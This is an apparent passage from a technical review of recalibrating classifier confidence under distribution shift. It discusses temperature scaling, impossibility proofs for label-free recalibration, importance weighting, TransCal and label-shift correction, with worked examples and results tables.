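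Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, ran a harsher version of the test on a question-answering system. The system finds relevant Wikipedia passages, then a model based on BERT picks out a short answer. The confidence is a softmax over up to 100 candidate answers. Because a question can have no correct candidate or several, they chose the temperature that minimises ECE, rather than NLL, on labelled questions.

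They resampled the questions so that the system got 90%, 50% or 10% of them right. The best temperatures were 0.47, 4.27 and 10.00. The search may have stopped at the top of its range, since 10.00 is a round number and still left an ECE of 11.5%. They also fitted the temperature at one accuracy and tested it at another. The table gives ECE in per cent. The last column shows the uncorrected system at the accuracy of the test set, which they measured separately.

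| Accuracy when fitting | Fitted temperature | ECE on the fitting set | Accuracy when testing | ECE on the test set | ECE without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 7.2 | 10% | 80.5 | 70.0 |
| 10% | 10.00 | 12.2 | 90% | 63.9 | 8.0 |

In both directions, the frozen temperature was worse than no correction. When the temperature was fitted on the 90% set, the calibration error on the 10% set almost equalled the 80-point difference in accuracy, so confidence stayed at around 90%.

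Most real shifts are milder than this. Si and colleagues also fitted a temperature on Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries, and applied it unchanged to three other question sets. On Natural Questions, the system answered 33% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 4.0% after correction. On TriviaQA, its accuracy was 34% and its ECE was 6.4%. Accuracy was lower on HotpotQA (25%) and SQuAD (12%), and the ECE rose to 12.5% and 12.4%. These errors were still much lower than without correction, when the ECE on the three sets was between 25% and 42%. Of the three, TriviaQA had the smallest change in accuracy and the lowest corrected ECE, as the optimality condition would lead us to expect. The relation isn't exact, though, because HotpotQA and SQuAD had almost the same ECE despite quite different accuracies.

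Si and colleagues conclude instead from these experiments that a calibration metric should not depend on accuracy, and that ECE is therefore misleading. They propose MacroCE, which is the mean of two averages: the error over correct predictions (one minus the confidence) and the error over wrong ones (the confidence). MacroCE was between 46.6% and 47.5% in all four measurements of their accuracy-swap experiment, so by this metric the calibration was about equally poor before and after the swap.

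MacroCE is useful for checking whether a network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A single temperature improves this very little, because raising T lowers the confidence of right and wrong predictions together. But MacroCE doesn't measure whether a confidence of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right. In the worked example, every prediction on a given dataset has the same confidence, so MacroCE is 50% at every temperature and every accuracy, even when the network is perfectly calibrated. Anyone who wants to use confidence as a probability needs a metric that depends on accuracy, as ECE does.

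### One temperature for many domains

An engineer who expects a shift could fit the temperature on a mixture of conditions instead of only on clean data. The resulting temperature is right for the mixture as a whole but may be wrong for every condition in it.

Suppose we pool equal numbers of source images and shift-B images from the worked example. The optimality condition becomes

$$4.0\,(0.90 - q_1) + 3.5\,(0.60 - q_2) = 0,$$

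where q₁ and q₂ are the scaled confidences on the two groups. The solution is T = 3.26, which gives a confidence of 0.77 on the source images and 0.75 on the shifted ones. The network is now underconfident by 13 points on the source images and overconfident by 14.5 on the shifted ones. With ten equal bins, these opposite errors cancel, and the pooled ECE is only about 1%.

Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, found the same effect in ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet images distorted by 15 types of corruption at five severities. These and the clean images make 76 domains. They fitted one temperature for a 50-layer ResNet on all the domains together. The network was then well calibrated on the pooled images, but much worse calibrated on many single domains, such as images with the strongest Gaussian noise.

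In their main experiment, they fitted the temperature on 31 of the domains: the clean images and the weakest and strongest severity of each corruption. On new images from these domains, the ResNet's ECE was 1.1% when the domains were pooled, but averaged 5.8% when computed separately for each domain. Part of that difference is probably noise. Each domain had roughly 5,000 test images spread over 100 bins, and with only about 50 images per bin, chance differences between confidence and accuracy raise the per-domain ECE.

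Yu and colleagues also report the difference between average confidence and accuracy on each domain, averaged over domains. This measure needs no bins, and the table gives it in percentage points. "Fitted" domains supplied data for the correction, and "new" domains did not. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells from different experiments. GLDv2 contains photographs of landmarks, and each contributing client counts as a domain. BiT-M-R50 is another 50-layer network.

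| Dataset and network | Fitted, no correction | Fitted, pooled T | Fitted, multi-domain | New, no correction | New, pooled T | New, multi-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet-C, BiT-M-R50 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| RxRx1, ResNet-50 | 33.7 | 9.6 | 1.6 | 26.2 | 13.7 | 4.8 |
| GLDv2, ResNet-50 | 9.6 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 8.1 |

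With a single pooled temperature, the ImageNet-C ResNet's confidence was still 4.7 points away from its accuracy on the average fitted domain, so the per-domain error is not just an effect of the bins. The BiT network's pooled ECE was 0.9% before any correction, so a pooled temperature could improve it very little, but its confidence was about six points away from its accuracy on the average domain.

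The "multi-domain" columns are for a method that lets the temperature depend on the input. It has three steps.

1. For each domain, fit a separate temperature on labelled validation data from that domain. Yu and colleagues observed that ordinary temperature scaling works on a domain when the fitting data come from it.
2. Run the validation images through the network and take the output of its second-to-last layer, a list of numbers that describes each image. Fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature of an image's domain from these numbers.
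3. For a new image, use the regression to predict a temperature and divide the image's logits by it.

The method doesn't need to know which domain a new image comes from. It works to the extent that the network's internal representation of an image predicts how unreliable the network is on images of that kind. It reduced the per-domain difference far more than a pooled temperature did on ImageNet-C and RxRx1, but gained little on GLDv2. On RxRx1, more flexible regressions performed almost the same as the linear one.

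The fitting data included the weakest and strongest ImageNet-C severities, and the new domains in the table fell between them. Yu and colleagues also tried the harder task of fitting on clean images and the four lower severities, then testing on the highest. The table shows the average ECE per domain, in per cent.

| Network | No correction | Pooled T | Multi-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 11.5 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
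| EfficientNet-b1 | 6.4 | 10.5 | 8.3 |
| BiT-M-R50 | 9.1 | 11.0 | 7.7 |
| ViT-Base | 7.0 | 7.3 | 6.2 |

The pooled temperature was worse than no correction for three of the four networks, even though the fitting data included many distorted images. The multi-domain method beat the pooled temperature every time, but it was worse than no correction for EfficientNet-b1. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because EfficientNet-b1's training included altered images that made it more accurate on severe corruption. If so, the regression, which was fitted only on milder corruption, predicted temperatures that were too high.

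The method also needs labelled data from several domains before the shift occurs. A hospital group with labelled scans from 20 sites could use it, but a single hospital with one validation set could not.

Yu and colleagues support the method with a theoretical bound on how far a fitted recalibration map can be from the best map for a new domain. Apart from a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows, the bound is the sum of three quantities. The first is the map's error on the labelled domains. The second is the distance between the new inputs and a weighted mixture of the old ones, which can be estimated from unlabelled data. The third is the error that would remain even with the single map that best serves both the old mixture and the new domain. It depends on the new domain's best map, and therefore on its labels. If the images in shifts A and B were identical, the distance would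 be the same for both, and only the third quantity could reflect that A needs a temperature of 2.52 and B one of 8.63.

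## Can unlabelled data show how to recalibrate after an arbitrary shift?

No procedure can find the right temperature from unlabelled data without assuming something about the shift. The logits alone aren't enough, as shifts A and B showed. A procedure that also used the network's internal representations or millions of unlabelled target images would still need such an assumption, and the proof takes a few lines.

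### Two worlds with the same data

Afrin and Shihab give a very short version of the argument in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, for language-model judges whose label is "correct" or "incorrect". The argument applies to any classifier if the label records whether the prediction was right.

A label-free procedure receives labelled source data, unlabelled target inputs and the model's scores on those inputs, and it returns corrected probabilities. Suppose that all the target inputs are identical and have the same score, and that a prediction on this input is right with probability 1/4 in one case and 3/4 in another. Only the target labels differ between the two cases, and the procedure never receives them, so it returns the same probability q in both.

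The calibration error is |q − 1/4| in the 25% world and |q − 3/4| in the 75% world. Since 1/4 and 3/4 are half a unit apart,

$$\left|q - \tfrac{1}{4}\right| + \left|q - \tfrac{3}{4}\right| \ge \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and at least one of the two errors is 1/4 or more. Choosing q = 1/2 gives an error of exactly 1/4 in both worlds. Any other choice does worse in at least one of them.

The proof uses a single repeated input for brevity, but the argument also works when inputs vary. Let every prediction be right with probability 1/4 in one world and 3/4 in the other, and let the procedure give each input x its own probability q(x). For every input, the distances from q(x) to 1/4 and to 3/4 add up to at least 1/2, so their averages do too. Randomising the output doesn't help, because the inequality holds for each random draw. If the probabilities are 0 and 1 instead of 1/4 and 3/4, the same argument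 gives an error of at least 1/2 in at least one world.

For shifts A and B, where the accuracies were 0.80 and 0.60, the confidence from any label-free procedure must differ from the accuracy by at least 10 percentage points under one of them. A temperature of about 4.1 gives a confidence of 0.70, which would differ by 10 points under both.

Giving every prediction the same confidence is no way out either, because the right constant is the target accuracy, which is unknown.

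### Calibration would reveal the accuracy

Let Q be the recalibrated confidence and let Y be 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. The calibration error without bins is

$$\text{CE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Q] - Q\,\bigr|,$$

the average distance between a stated confidence and the accuracy of the predictions that receive it. Without the absolute value, the same average is

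$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Q] - Q\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[Q],$$

which is the accuracy minus the mean confidence. Positive and negative gaps can cancel in this average but not in the calibration error, so

$$\text{CE} \ge \bigl|\text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}\bigr|.$$

For the 100 predictions in the first section, the two sides of the bound are 0.095 and 0.075. The bound is almost exact for the uncorrected network of Su and colleagues on the unseen subtypes of IN-25, where the difference is 21.6 points and the ECE is 21.7%. Nearly all of that error was therefore overconfidence, with very little cancelling between bins.

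Afrin and Shihab show that if recalibrated confidence equals accuracy on average on source data, the calibration error on target data is at least the drop in accuracy minus the drop in mean confidence. Under shift B, accuracy fell by 30 points and mean confidence at the frozen temperature fell by 3, which gives the 27 points of overconfidence in the table.

Suppose a procedure could recalibrate a network without labels, leave its predicted classes unchanged as temperature scaling does, and guarantee a calibration error of at most 2 points on every target distribution. The network's average corrected confidence would then always be within 2 points of its accuracy on the target distribution. Since computing average confidence requires only unlabelled inputs, such a guarantee would also make it possible to estimate accuracy without labels.

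### When unlabelled data determine the accuracy

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves an impossibility result for accuracy estimation. Even with exact knowledge of the source distribution, including labels, and of the target input distribution, an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy is identifiable only when this knowledge and the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible P(Y | X) on the target.

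One half of the proof is simple. If only one P(Y | X) is possible, we can compute any classifier's accuracy by averaging its probability of being correct over the target inputs.

For the other half, suppose two candidates remain and disagree on some inputs. We can build a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever candidate one gives class 1 a higher probability than candidate two does, and class 1 wherever candidate one gives it a lower probability. If class 1 has probability 0.9 under candidate one and 0.6 under candidate two, this classifier predicts class 0 and is wrong 90% of the time under candidate one but 60% under candidate two. On every input where the candidates disagree, the classifier is more likely to be wrong under candidate one. Its accuracy therefore depends on which candidate is true, and the available data fit both.

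So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to their own method, which estimates accuracy from the share of target inputs whose confidence is above a threshold.

This proof uses a classifier constructed to suit the two candidates, so it doesn't show that every classifier's accuracy is unidentifiable. Sometimes the accuracy is the same whichever candidate is true, but the right recalibration map can still be unknown.

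### Accuracy alone would not be enough

Afrin and Shihab construct a case in which a judge scores half of all answers 0.25 and the other half 0.75. These scores are perfectly calibrated on source data, so the best recalibration map leaves them unchanged. They then compare two possible targets with the same scores in the same proportions.

| Data | Right when the score is 0.25 | Right when the score is 0.75 | Accuracy | Calibration error |
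|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| Unchanged target | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| Reversed target | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0.5 |

Accuracy is 50% and the mean score is 0.5 on the source and both targets. The gap between source and target accuracy and the bound from the mean confidence are therefore zero for both targets. Yet the same map has no calibration error on one target and an error of 50 points on the other.

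The accuracy can also hide failures milder than a complete reversal. If the scores stop being informative, so that the judge is right half the time at either score, the accuracy is again 50% and the calibration error is 25 points.

Knowing a model's overall accuracy on the target data is not enough to recalibrate it, because calibration requires the accuracy at each level of confidence. Measuring accuracy on the target data also takes labels, and an engineer could use those labels to fit a new temperature instead.

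### One inbox, two explanations

Garg and colleagues also give a less artificial example, with two common kinds of shift. Each input is a single number, normally distributed around one mean for class 0 and another for class 1. The target inputs come from the same two distributions, mixed in different proportions. Label shift could produce this change, but so could covariate shift, which allows any change in the distribution of inputs.

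The same thing can happen with a spam filter that checks only whether an email contains a link. Suppose half of the source mail is spam, and 40% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail contain links. An email with a link is then spam with probability 0.80, and one without a link with probability 0.40. The filter outputs these probabilities and classifies an email as spam only if it has a link. In the source mail, 25% of emails have links. After deployment, the share falls to 13%, and the new emails have no labels.

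| Explanation | Spam probability with a link | Spam probability without a link | Share of spam | Filter's accuracy | Calibration error of the old probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.80 | 0.40 | 45% | 63% | 0 |
| Label shift | 0.31 | 0.07 | 10% | 85% | 0.35 |

Both explanations predict that exactly 13% of emails contain links, so collecting more unlabelled emails can't show the engineer which one is right. If covariate shift is the cause, the old probabilities are still correct, and adjusting them for label shift would introduce an error of 35 percentage points. If label shift is the cause, leaving them unchanged causes an error of the same size.

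In Garg and colleagues' example, the two explanations give different error rates for most classifiers, and one such classifier is enough for the argument. They state that the rates differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong because one term in their derivation has the wrong sign. The rates are equal if the two classes are equally common in the source data and the classifier's threshold lies halfway between the two means.

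### Where the argument comes from

The two-world argument is older than the work on calibration. Domain adaptation means learning a classifier for a target distribution from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked which assumptions make this possible.

One of their constructions uses closely spaced points on a line, numbered in order. The source inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0. The target inputs are the even-numbered points, and their unknown labels are all 1 in one world and all 0 in the other. Whatever classifier a learner produces, it is wrong in one world on every even-numbered point it gets right in the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. This is the same argument as for calibration, with error rates in place of calibration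 errors and label probabilities of 0 and 1.

Covariate shift and similar inputs are not enough, even together, to determine how to recalibrate from unlabelled data, because the construction satisfies both conditions. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no input occurs in both the source and the target, so their label probabilities never conflict. The source and target inputs are also very close by a standard measure, the largest difference between the shares of source and target inputs in any interval. That difference shrinks towards zero as the points get closer together.

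Ben-David and colleagues also prove that covariate shift is not enough, even when some simple classifier does well on both source and target. An earlier result shows that such a classifier is enough without covariate shift if the source and target inputs are similar.

Real data can resemble the example of odd and even points. Two photographs are almost never identical pixel for pixel, so a source sample and a target sample of photographs will rarely share an input. Ben-David and colleagues note that any pattern of labels in the two samples is then consistent with covariate shift. Assuming covariate shift therefore adds no information unless the labels at one input also constrain the labels at nearby inputs.

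Another pair of examples concerns reweighting, which gives more weight to source data that resembles the target inputs. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and each classifier predicts 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The source labels are 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. The best cut-off on the source data is 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth of the inputs. The target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1.

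A learner that reweights the source data uses only source examples in that top tenth, where the labels are all 1, and so moves the cut-off to 1. This cuts the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are also 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0, which violates covariate shift. The learner receives the same data in both cases. Importance weighting applies the same idea to recalibration and has the same problem.

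Unlabelled data can still be valuable under some assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples a learner needs grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. But they also describe settings in which most samples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often much cheaper to collect than labels.

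### Prediction sets have the same problem

Some systems return a set of plausible classes instead of one class with a probability. The usual requirement, called coverage, is that the set contains the true class at least, say, 90% of the time. A system can always meet this requirement after any shift by listing every class. Coverage is therefore possible without labels, but the sets have to be larger.

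*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) shows how large prediction sets can become when coverage must be guaranteed without target labels. Unlabelled target inputs can't rule out the possibility that every class is equally likely whatever the input. If so, a set of k classes out of K contains the true one with probability k/K. With 1,000 classes, 90% coverage then takes sets of 900 classes on average, which are useless. A procedure that guarantees coverage without labels or further assumptions must produce sets this large even when the classifier is excellent, because it can't tell the two cases apart.

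Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a related result for a stricter requirement, 90% coverage within every class. For example, suppose that 30% of the scans at a new hospital look unlike a certain disease, and that another 10% look like it and do show it. In the first case, none of the unusual scans show the disease. In the second, all of them do, so 40% of all scans show it. To cover the disease in the second case, a procedure can miss at most a tenth of those scans, or 4% of the total, so it has to list the disease on unusual scans amounting to at least 26% of all scans. Without labels, it can't tell the two cases apart, so it does the same in the first case, where all of those entries are unnecessary.

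Han and colleagues also calculate how many target labels would solve the problem. With 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence that every class reaches it, their method needs 74 labelled examples per class before it can return anything shorter than the full list of classes.

### How far the argument reaches

The proofs show that every label-free procedure fails on some shift, but a given procedure may still work on a given shift. In the 25% world, a procedure that returns 0.25 is perfectly calibrated, and a frozen temperature is right whenever nothing relevant has changed. Temperature scaling reduced the error of most networks on distorted photographs, which is consistent with the proofs because those experiments covered particular shifts that happened to suit it.

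Han and colleagues replaced a single coverage threshold with one for each class, fitted on source data. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, this raised the average coverage of the worst tenth of classes from 56% to 71%. On a shift from sketches to photographs with 345 classes, the same change lowered that figure from 87% to 78% and nearly tripled the size of the prediction sets. They found that no statistic of the source thresholds alone predicted whether the change would help or hurt.

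More unlabelled data doesn't weaken the argument, because the proof by Garg and colleagues already assumes exact knowledge of the target input distribution, which is what an infinite unlabelled sample would provide. Han and colleagues note that more target inputs give a more precise estimate of that distribution but can't show which labels go with the inputs. A better model doesn't help either, since anything it computes from the same source data and target inputs is the same in both worlds.

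Restricting the possible worlds, even partially, weakens the argument. If an engineer knows that every target prediction is right with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, a confidence of 0.7 is off by at most 10 percentage points. If the range is 0.68 to 0.72, the error is at most 2 points. These guarantees depend on the range being correct, and the evidence for it has to come from a source other than the unlabelled data.

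Some researchers think worst-case results are too pessimistic about practice. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) point out that many large models do well on data quite different from their training data. They study classification accuracy, not calibration, and assume that the inputs can be represented in a way that makes source and target data alike while keeping the information relevant to the label.

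One example uses points in a plane and a learner who knows that either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate is enough to classify both source and target. The data the learner needs depend on the problem. In one case, the horizontal coordinate classifies the source points badly, so source data alone show that the vertical coordinate is the right one. In another, both coordinates classify the source points well, but the target points lie far from all source points along the horizontal axis, so the learner also needs unlabelled target data to identify the vertical coordinate as the right one.

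In the last case, each coordinate classifies the source perfectly and places the target points close to source points, but the two coordinates give the target points different labels. The two-world problem therefore remains despite a strong assumption. No amount of unlabelled data can solve it, but a few labelled target points are enough because the learner only has to choose between two candidates.

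## Which assumptions about the shift make recalibration without new labels possible?

Researchers mostly rely on one of two assumptions, covariate shift or label shift. Under covariate shift, the classifier is still right as often on each kind of input as it was on the labelled source data, so only the mix of inputs needs correcting. Under label shift, the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so only the new class frequencies are unknown. Engineers can estimate either the new mix of inputs or the new class frequencies from unlabelled target data.

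### Reweighting the source data under covariate shift

Write p_s(x) and p_t(x) for the densities of the source and target inputs, and ℓ(x, y) for the loss of a recalibrated prediction, such as its NLL. The average loss on the target is

$$\mathbb{E}_t[\ell] = \int p_t(x)\sum_y P_t(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y)\,dx = \int p_s(x)\,\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\sum_y P_s(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_s[w(X)\,\ell(X,Y)],$$

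where w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x) is the importance weight. The middle step replaces P_t(y | x) with P_s(y | x), which covariate shift allows. It also divides by p_s(x), so every input that can occur in the target must be possible in the source too, a condition called overlap. The last expression contains only source labels. An engineer who knows w can therefore fit a temperature by minimising the weighted loss on the old validation set. With enough data, this gives the same temperature as fitting on labelled target data.

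In the first section's camera example, the share of night pictures rose from one quarter to three quarters, so the weight is 3 for a night picture and 1/3 for a daylight one. The classifier was right on half of the night pictures and 90% of the daylight ones. On a validation set of 75 daylight and 25 night pictures, the weighted accuracy is (75 × 1/3 × 0.9 + 25 × 3 × 0.5)/100 = 60%, which is the accuracy in the new place.

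Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because a quarter of the pictures now carry three quarters of the weight. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is 43 here instead of 100. If only one of the 100 validation pictures had been taken at night, its weight would be 75 and the effective sample size would be less than two. The estimated accuracy would then be 97.5% if the classifier got that picture right and 22.5% if it didn't.

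### Estimating the weights

For photographs or text, nobody knows the two densities, but estimating their ratio is easier than estimating each one. The usual method is to train a second classifier, the domain classifier, to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it sees equal numbers of both and g(x) is the probability that x comes from the source, Bayes' rule gives

$$g(x) = \frac{p_s(x)}{p_s(x)+p_t(x)} = \frac{1}{1+w(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x) = \frac{1-g(x)}{g(x)}.$$

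A night picture in the example has g = 0.25 and so a weight of 3. When g is small, a tiny error in it changes the weight a lot. A g of 0.02 gives a weight of 49, and a g of 0.01 gives 99.

In *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) assume that no weight exceeds some number U. They prove that the target calibration error is then at most a weighted source error plus a term for the domain classifier's error, which is multiplied by (1 + U)⁴. With U = 10, that factor is 14,641, so a domain classifier whose mean squared error is only 0.0001 above the best possible adds about 1.5 to the bound. The calibration error they use can never exceed 2, so the bound is more useful as a warning about large weights than as a guarantee.

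### What Park and colleagues did

Their method tries to avoid large weights by changing the representation of the inputs.

1. Take the output of the trained network's second-to-last layer, and train a further layer on top of it. This layer has to keep the source classes apart while making source and target inputs hard to tell apart.
2. Freeze the new layer, train a fresh domain classifier on its output, and recalibrate that classifier with its own temperature.
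3. Convert its probabilities to weights.
4. Fit a temperature on the labelled source validation data by minimising the weighted Brier score.

The tests used three digit datasets (MNIST and USPS are handwritten, SVHN shows house numbers in street photographs) and pictures of office objects from Amazon and a DSLR camera. The table gives ECE on the target data in per cent, averaged over ten runs, with the standard deviation for the full method.

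| Source and target | Classification error | No correction | Frozen temperature | Weights only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST | 47.4 | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 ± 4.7 |
| MNIST to USPS | 22.5 | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 ± 1.5 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 34.1 | 33.9 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 21.6 ± 5.4 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 70.4 | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 ± 5.6 |
| DSLR to Amazon | 70.1 | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 ± 2.8 |

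The full method beat the frozen temperature in all five cases, but weighting alone was worse than the frozen temperature in two. In the last row, almost all of the gain came from the new layer, since that layer without weights gave an ECE of 21.4%.

The frozen temperature also did severe harm in the last row. All of the network's calibration error there was overconfidence, so its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE. The temperature raised that confidence from about 65% to 96%, although accuracy was only 30%. The validation set had 74 images, and the network was probably underconfident on them.

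All ten runs used the same training and validation data, so the standard deviations come only from randomness in the algorithm. Park and colleagues attribute them to the domain classifier, and found that an image's estimated weight could vary greatly from run to run. On the shift from MNIST to SVHN, most weights were close to zero, so the temperature depended on a few relevant images.

### TransCal

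In *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) studied networks that had been trained on unlabelled target data to make them more accurate there. This training raised target accuracy but also raised ECE. They proposed a correction called TransCal.

1. Freeze the adapted network and compute its features for the source and target images.
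2. Train a logistic regression on these features as the domain classifier, and compute a weight for each labelled source validation image.
3. Raise every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, for example, a weight of 81 becomes 9, and a weight of 1 stays at 1.
4. Compute a weighted ECE on the validation images and adjust it for chance. The weights should average 1, so if they happen to average more in this sample, TransCal subtracts the error that this excess would be expected to add. It makes a similar adjustment for the share of correct source predictions.
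5. Choose T and λ together to make the adjusted error as small as possible.

Wang and colleagues write the weighted ECE as if it were an average of losses on single examples, which it isn't. The identity still applies if the weights go inside each bin, before the absolute value is taken. Step 5 is a more serious worry because the search selects λ to make the estimated error small, and this can favor a λ for which the estimate is wrong.

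The results are nonetheless good. The table gives target ECE in per cent, and its last column is for a temperature fitted with target labels. CDAN, MDD and MCD are three ways of adapting a network to unlabelled target data. Office-Home has 65 kinds of object in four styles, such as clip art and photographs. In VisDA, the shift is from simulated to real images.

| Task | No correction | Frozen temperature | Park and colleagues | TransCal | Target labels |
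|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, CDAN (9 shifts) | 26.8 | 16.8 | 19.8 | 13.5 | 6.2 |
| Office-Home, MDD (6 shifts) | 22.7 | 17.5 | 18.0 | 11.6 | 6.1 |
| ImageNet to sketches, MDD | 19.7 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| VisDA, MDD | 30.5 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| VisDA, MCD | 25.7 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Amazon reviews (12 shifts) | 16.7 | 9.2 | not reported | 5.9 | 2.2 |

TransCal had the lowest error of the label-free methods in every row, but its error was still about two to four times that of a temperature fitted with labels. The method of Park and colleagues did no better than a frozen temperature in most rows, though a competitor ran this test. On the CDAN networks, removing the power λ raised TransCal's average error from 13.5% to 14.5%, and removing the adjustments for chance raised it to 18.6%, so the noise in the weighted estimate mattered more than the largest weights.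 Averages also hide some failures. On one of the nine shifts, from photographs to product pictures, TransCal raised the error from 14.5% without correction to 15.6%.

*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proposes a similar weighting that can be combined with any existing recalibration method. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021), Salvador, Voleti and colleagues object that Park's method and TransCal both need access to the network's features and new weights for every new type and strength of corruption.

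A deeper problem with computing weights from features is that covariate shift can hold for the images but not for the features. Suppose the camera network's features don't record how bright a picture is. The domain classifier then can't tell the old place from the new one, so every weight is 1, and the weighted accuracy stays at 80% while the real accuracy is 60%. Each picture's correct label is unchanged, but the probability that the network is right, given its features, has changed, and the weighting relies on that probability staying fixed.

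Methods that don't use importance weights have to assume something else. *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) modifies the network's accuracy on source data to estimate its accuracy on the target, then adjusts confidence to match that estimate. It reports significantly better results than methods based on importance weighting. If the accuracy estimate is wrong, the confidence will be wrong by about as much.

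### Correcting the odds under label shift

Label shift needs only one weight per class instead of one per input. By Bayes' rule, P_s(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) P_s(y), and P_t(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) P_t(y). Label shift means that p(x | y) is the same in both, so it cancels when we divide one by the other:

$$P_t(y\mid x) = \frac{w_y\,P_s(y\mid x)}{\sum_k w_k\,P_s(k\mid x)}, \qquad w_y = \frac{P_t(y)}{P_s(y)}.$$

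In the first section's spam example, spam fell from 50% of the mail to 10%. The weights are then 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for spam and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for legitimate mail, and a source probability of 0.8 becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 1.8 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.16}{0.52} = 0.31.$$

With two classes, the correction multiplies the odds of spam by the ratio of the two weights, which is 1/9 here. An email needs a source probability of spam above 0.9 to remain more likely spam than legitimate after the correction.

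Label shift subtracts the same constant, ln 9 ≈ 2.2, from the log-odds of every case. The constant b in Platt scaling can make this correction, but a temperature cannot, because it never moves a probability across one half. The correction therefore changes some predicted classes, and accuracy improves along with calibration.

A model calibrated on the source still needs to be corrected for label shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, show this with two classes that are equally common in the source, while one makes up 80% of the target. Even the true source probabilities are miscalibrated on the target, where a case with a source probability of 0.5 of belonging to that class has a true probability of 0.8. They also recalibrated a linear classifier by binning and then corrected it for the shift. Class weights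 estimated from the data gave almost the same result as the true weights, and both were close to perfect calibration.

Class weights can also restore the coverage of prediction sets. *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (Choi, 2026) tests this in a simulation with a numerical target. Under the strongest shift, intervals meant to cover 90% of cases covered only 83.9%, and weighting brought coverage back to 90%. However, Choi gave the method the true size of the shift, which an engineer has to estimate in practice.

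### Estimating class frequencies without labels

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) deals with classifiers whose training data have different class frequencies from the real world, as in medical studies that recruit fixed numbers of patients and healthy people. In *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning* (2022), Saerens and Decaestecker recall that their own problem was classifying land cover from remote sensing images.

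Their procedure is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It alternates between correcting every target probability with the current guess of the class frequencies and averaging the corrected probabilities to get a new guess. For example, the spam filter from the previous section gives 0.80 to emails with a link and 0.40 to the rest. Half of the source mail was spam, and 13% of the new emails have links. With 50% as the starting guess, the first average is 0.13 × 0.80 + 0.87 × 0.40 = 45%. Correcting the two probabilities for 45% spam and averaging again gives 41%, and the next rounds give 37% and 34%. The guesses keep falling until they reach 10%, where the corrected probabilities are 0.31 and 0.07 and their average is 10% again.

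A method by Lipton and colleagues (2018) uses only the predicted classes. On labelled source data, the filter flags 40% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. If a share π of the new mail is spam, the filter should flag 0.4π + 0.1(1 − π) of it. If it flags 13% of the new mail, then π = 10%. With more classes, there is one such equation per class, and the engineer solves them together using the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it predicts each class for each true class.

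This works badly with a weak classifier. If the filter flagged 40% of spam and 35% of legitimate mail, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would move the estimate of π by 20 points, compared with about 3 for the filter above. A later variant adds a penalty that keeps the weights from becoming extreme when the target sample is small.

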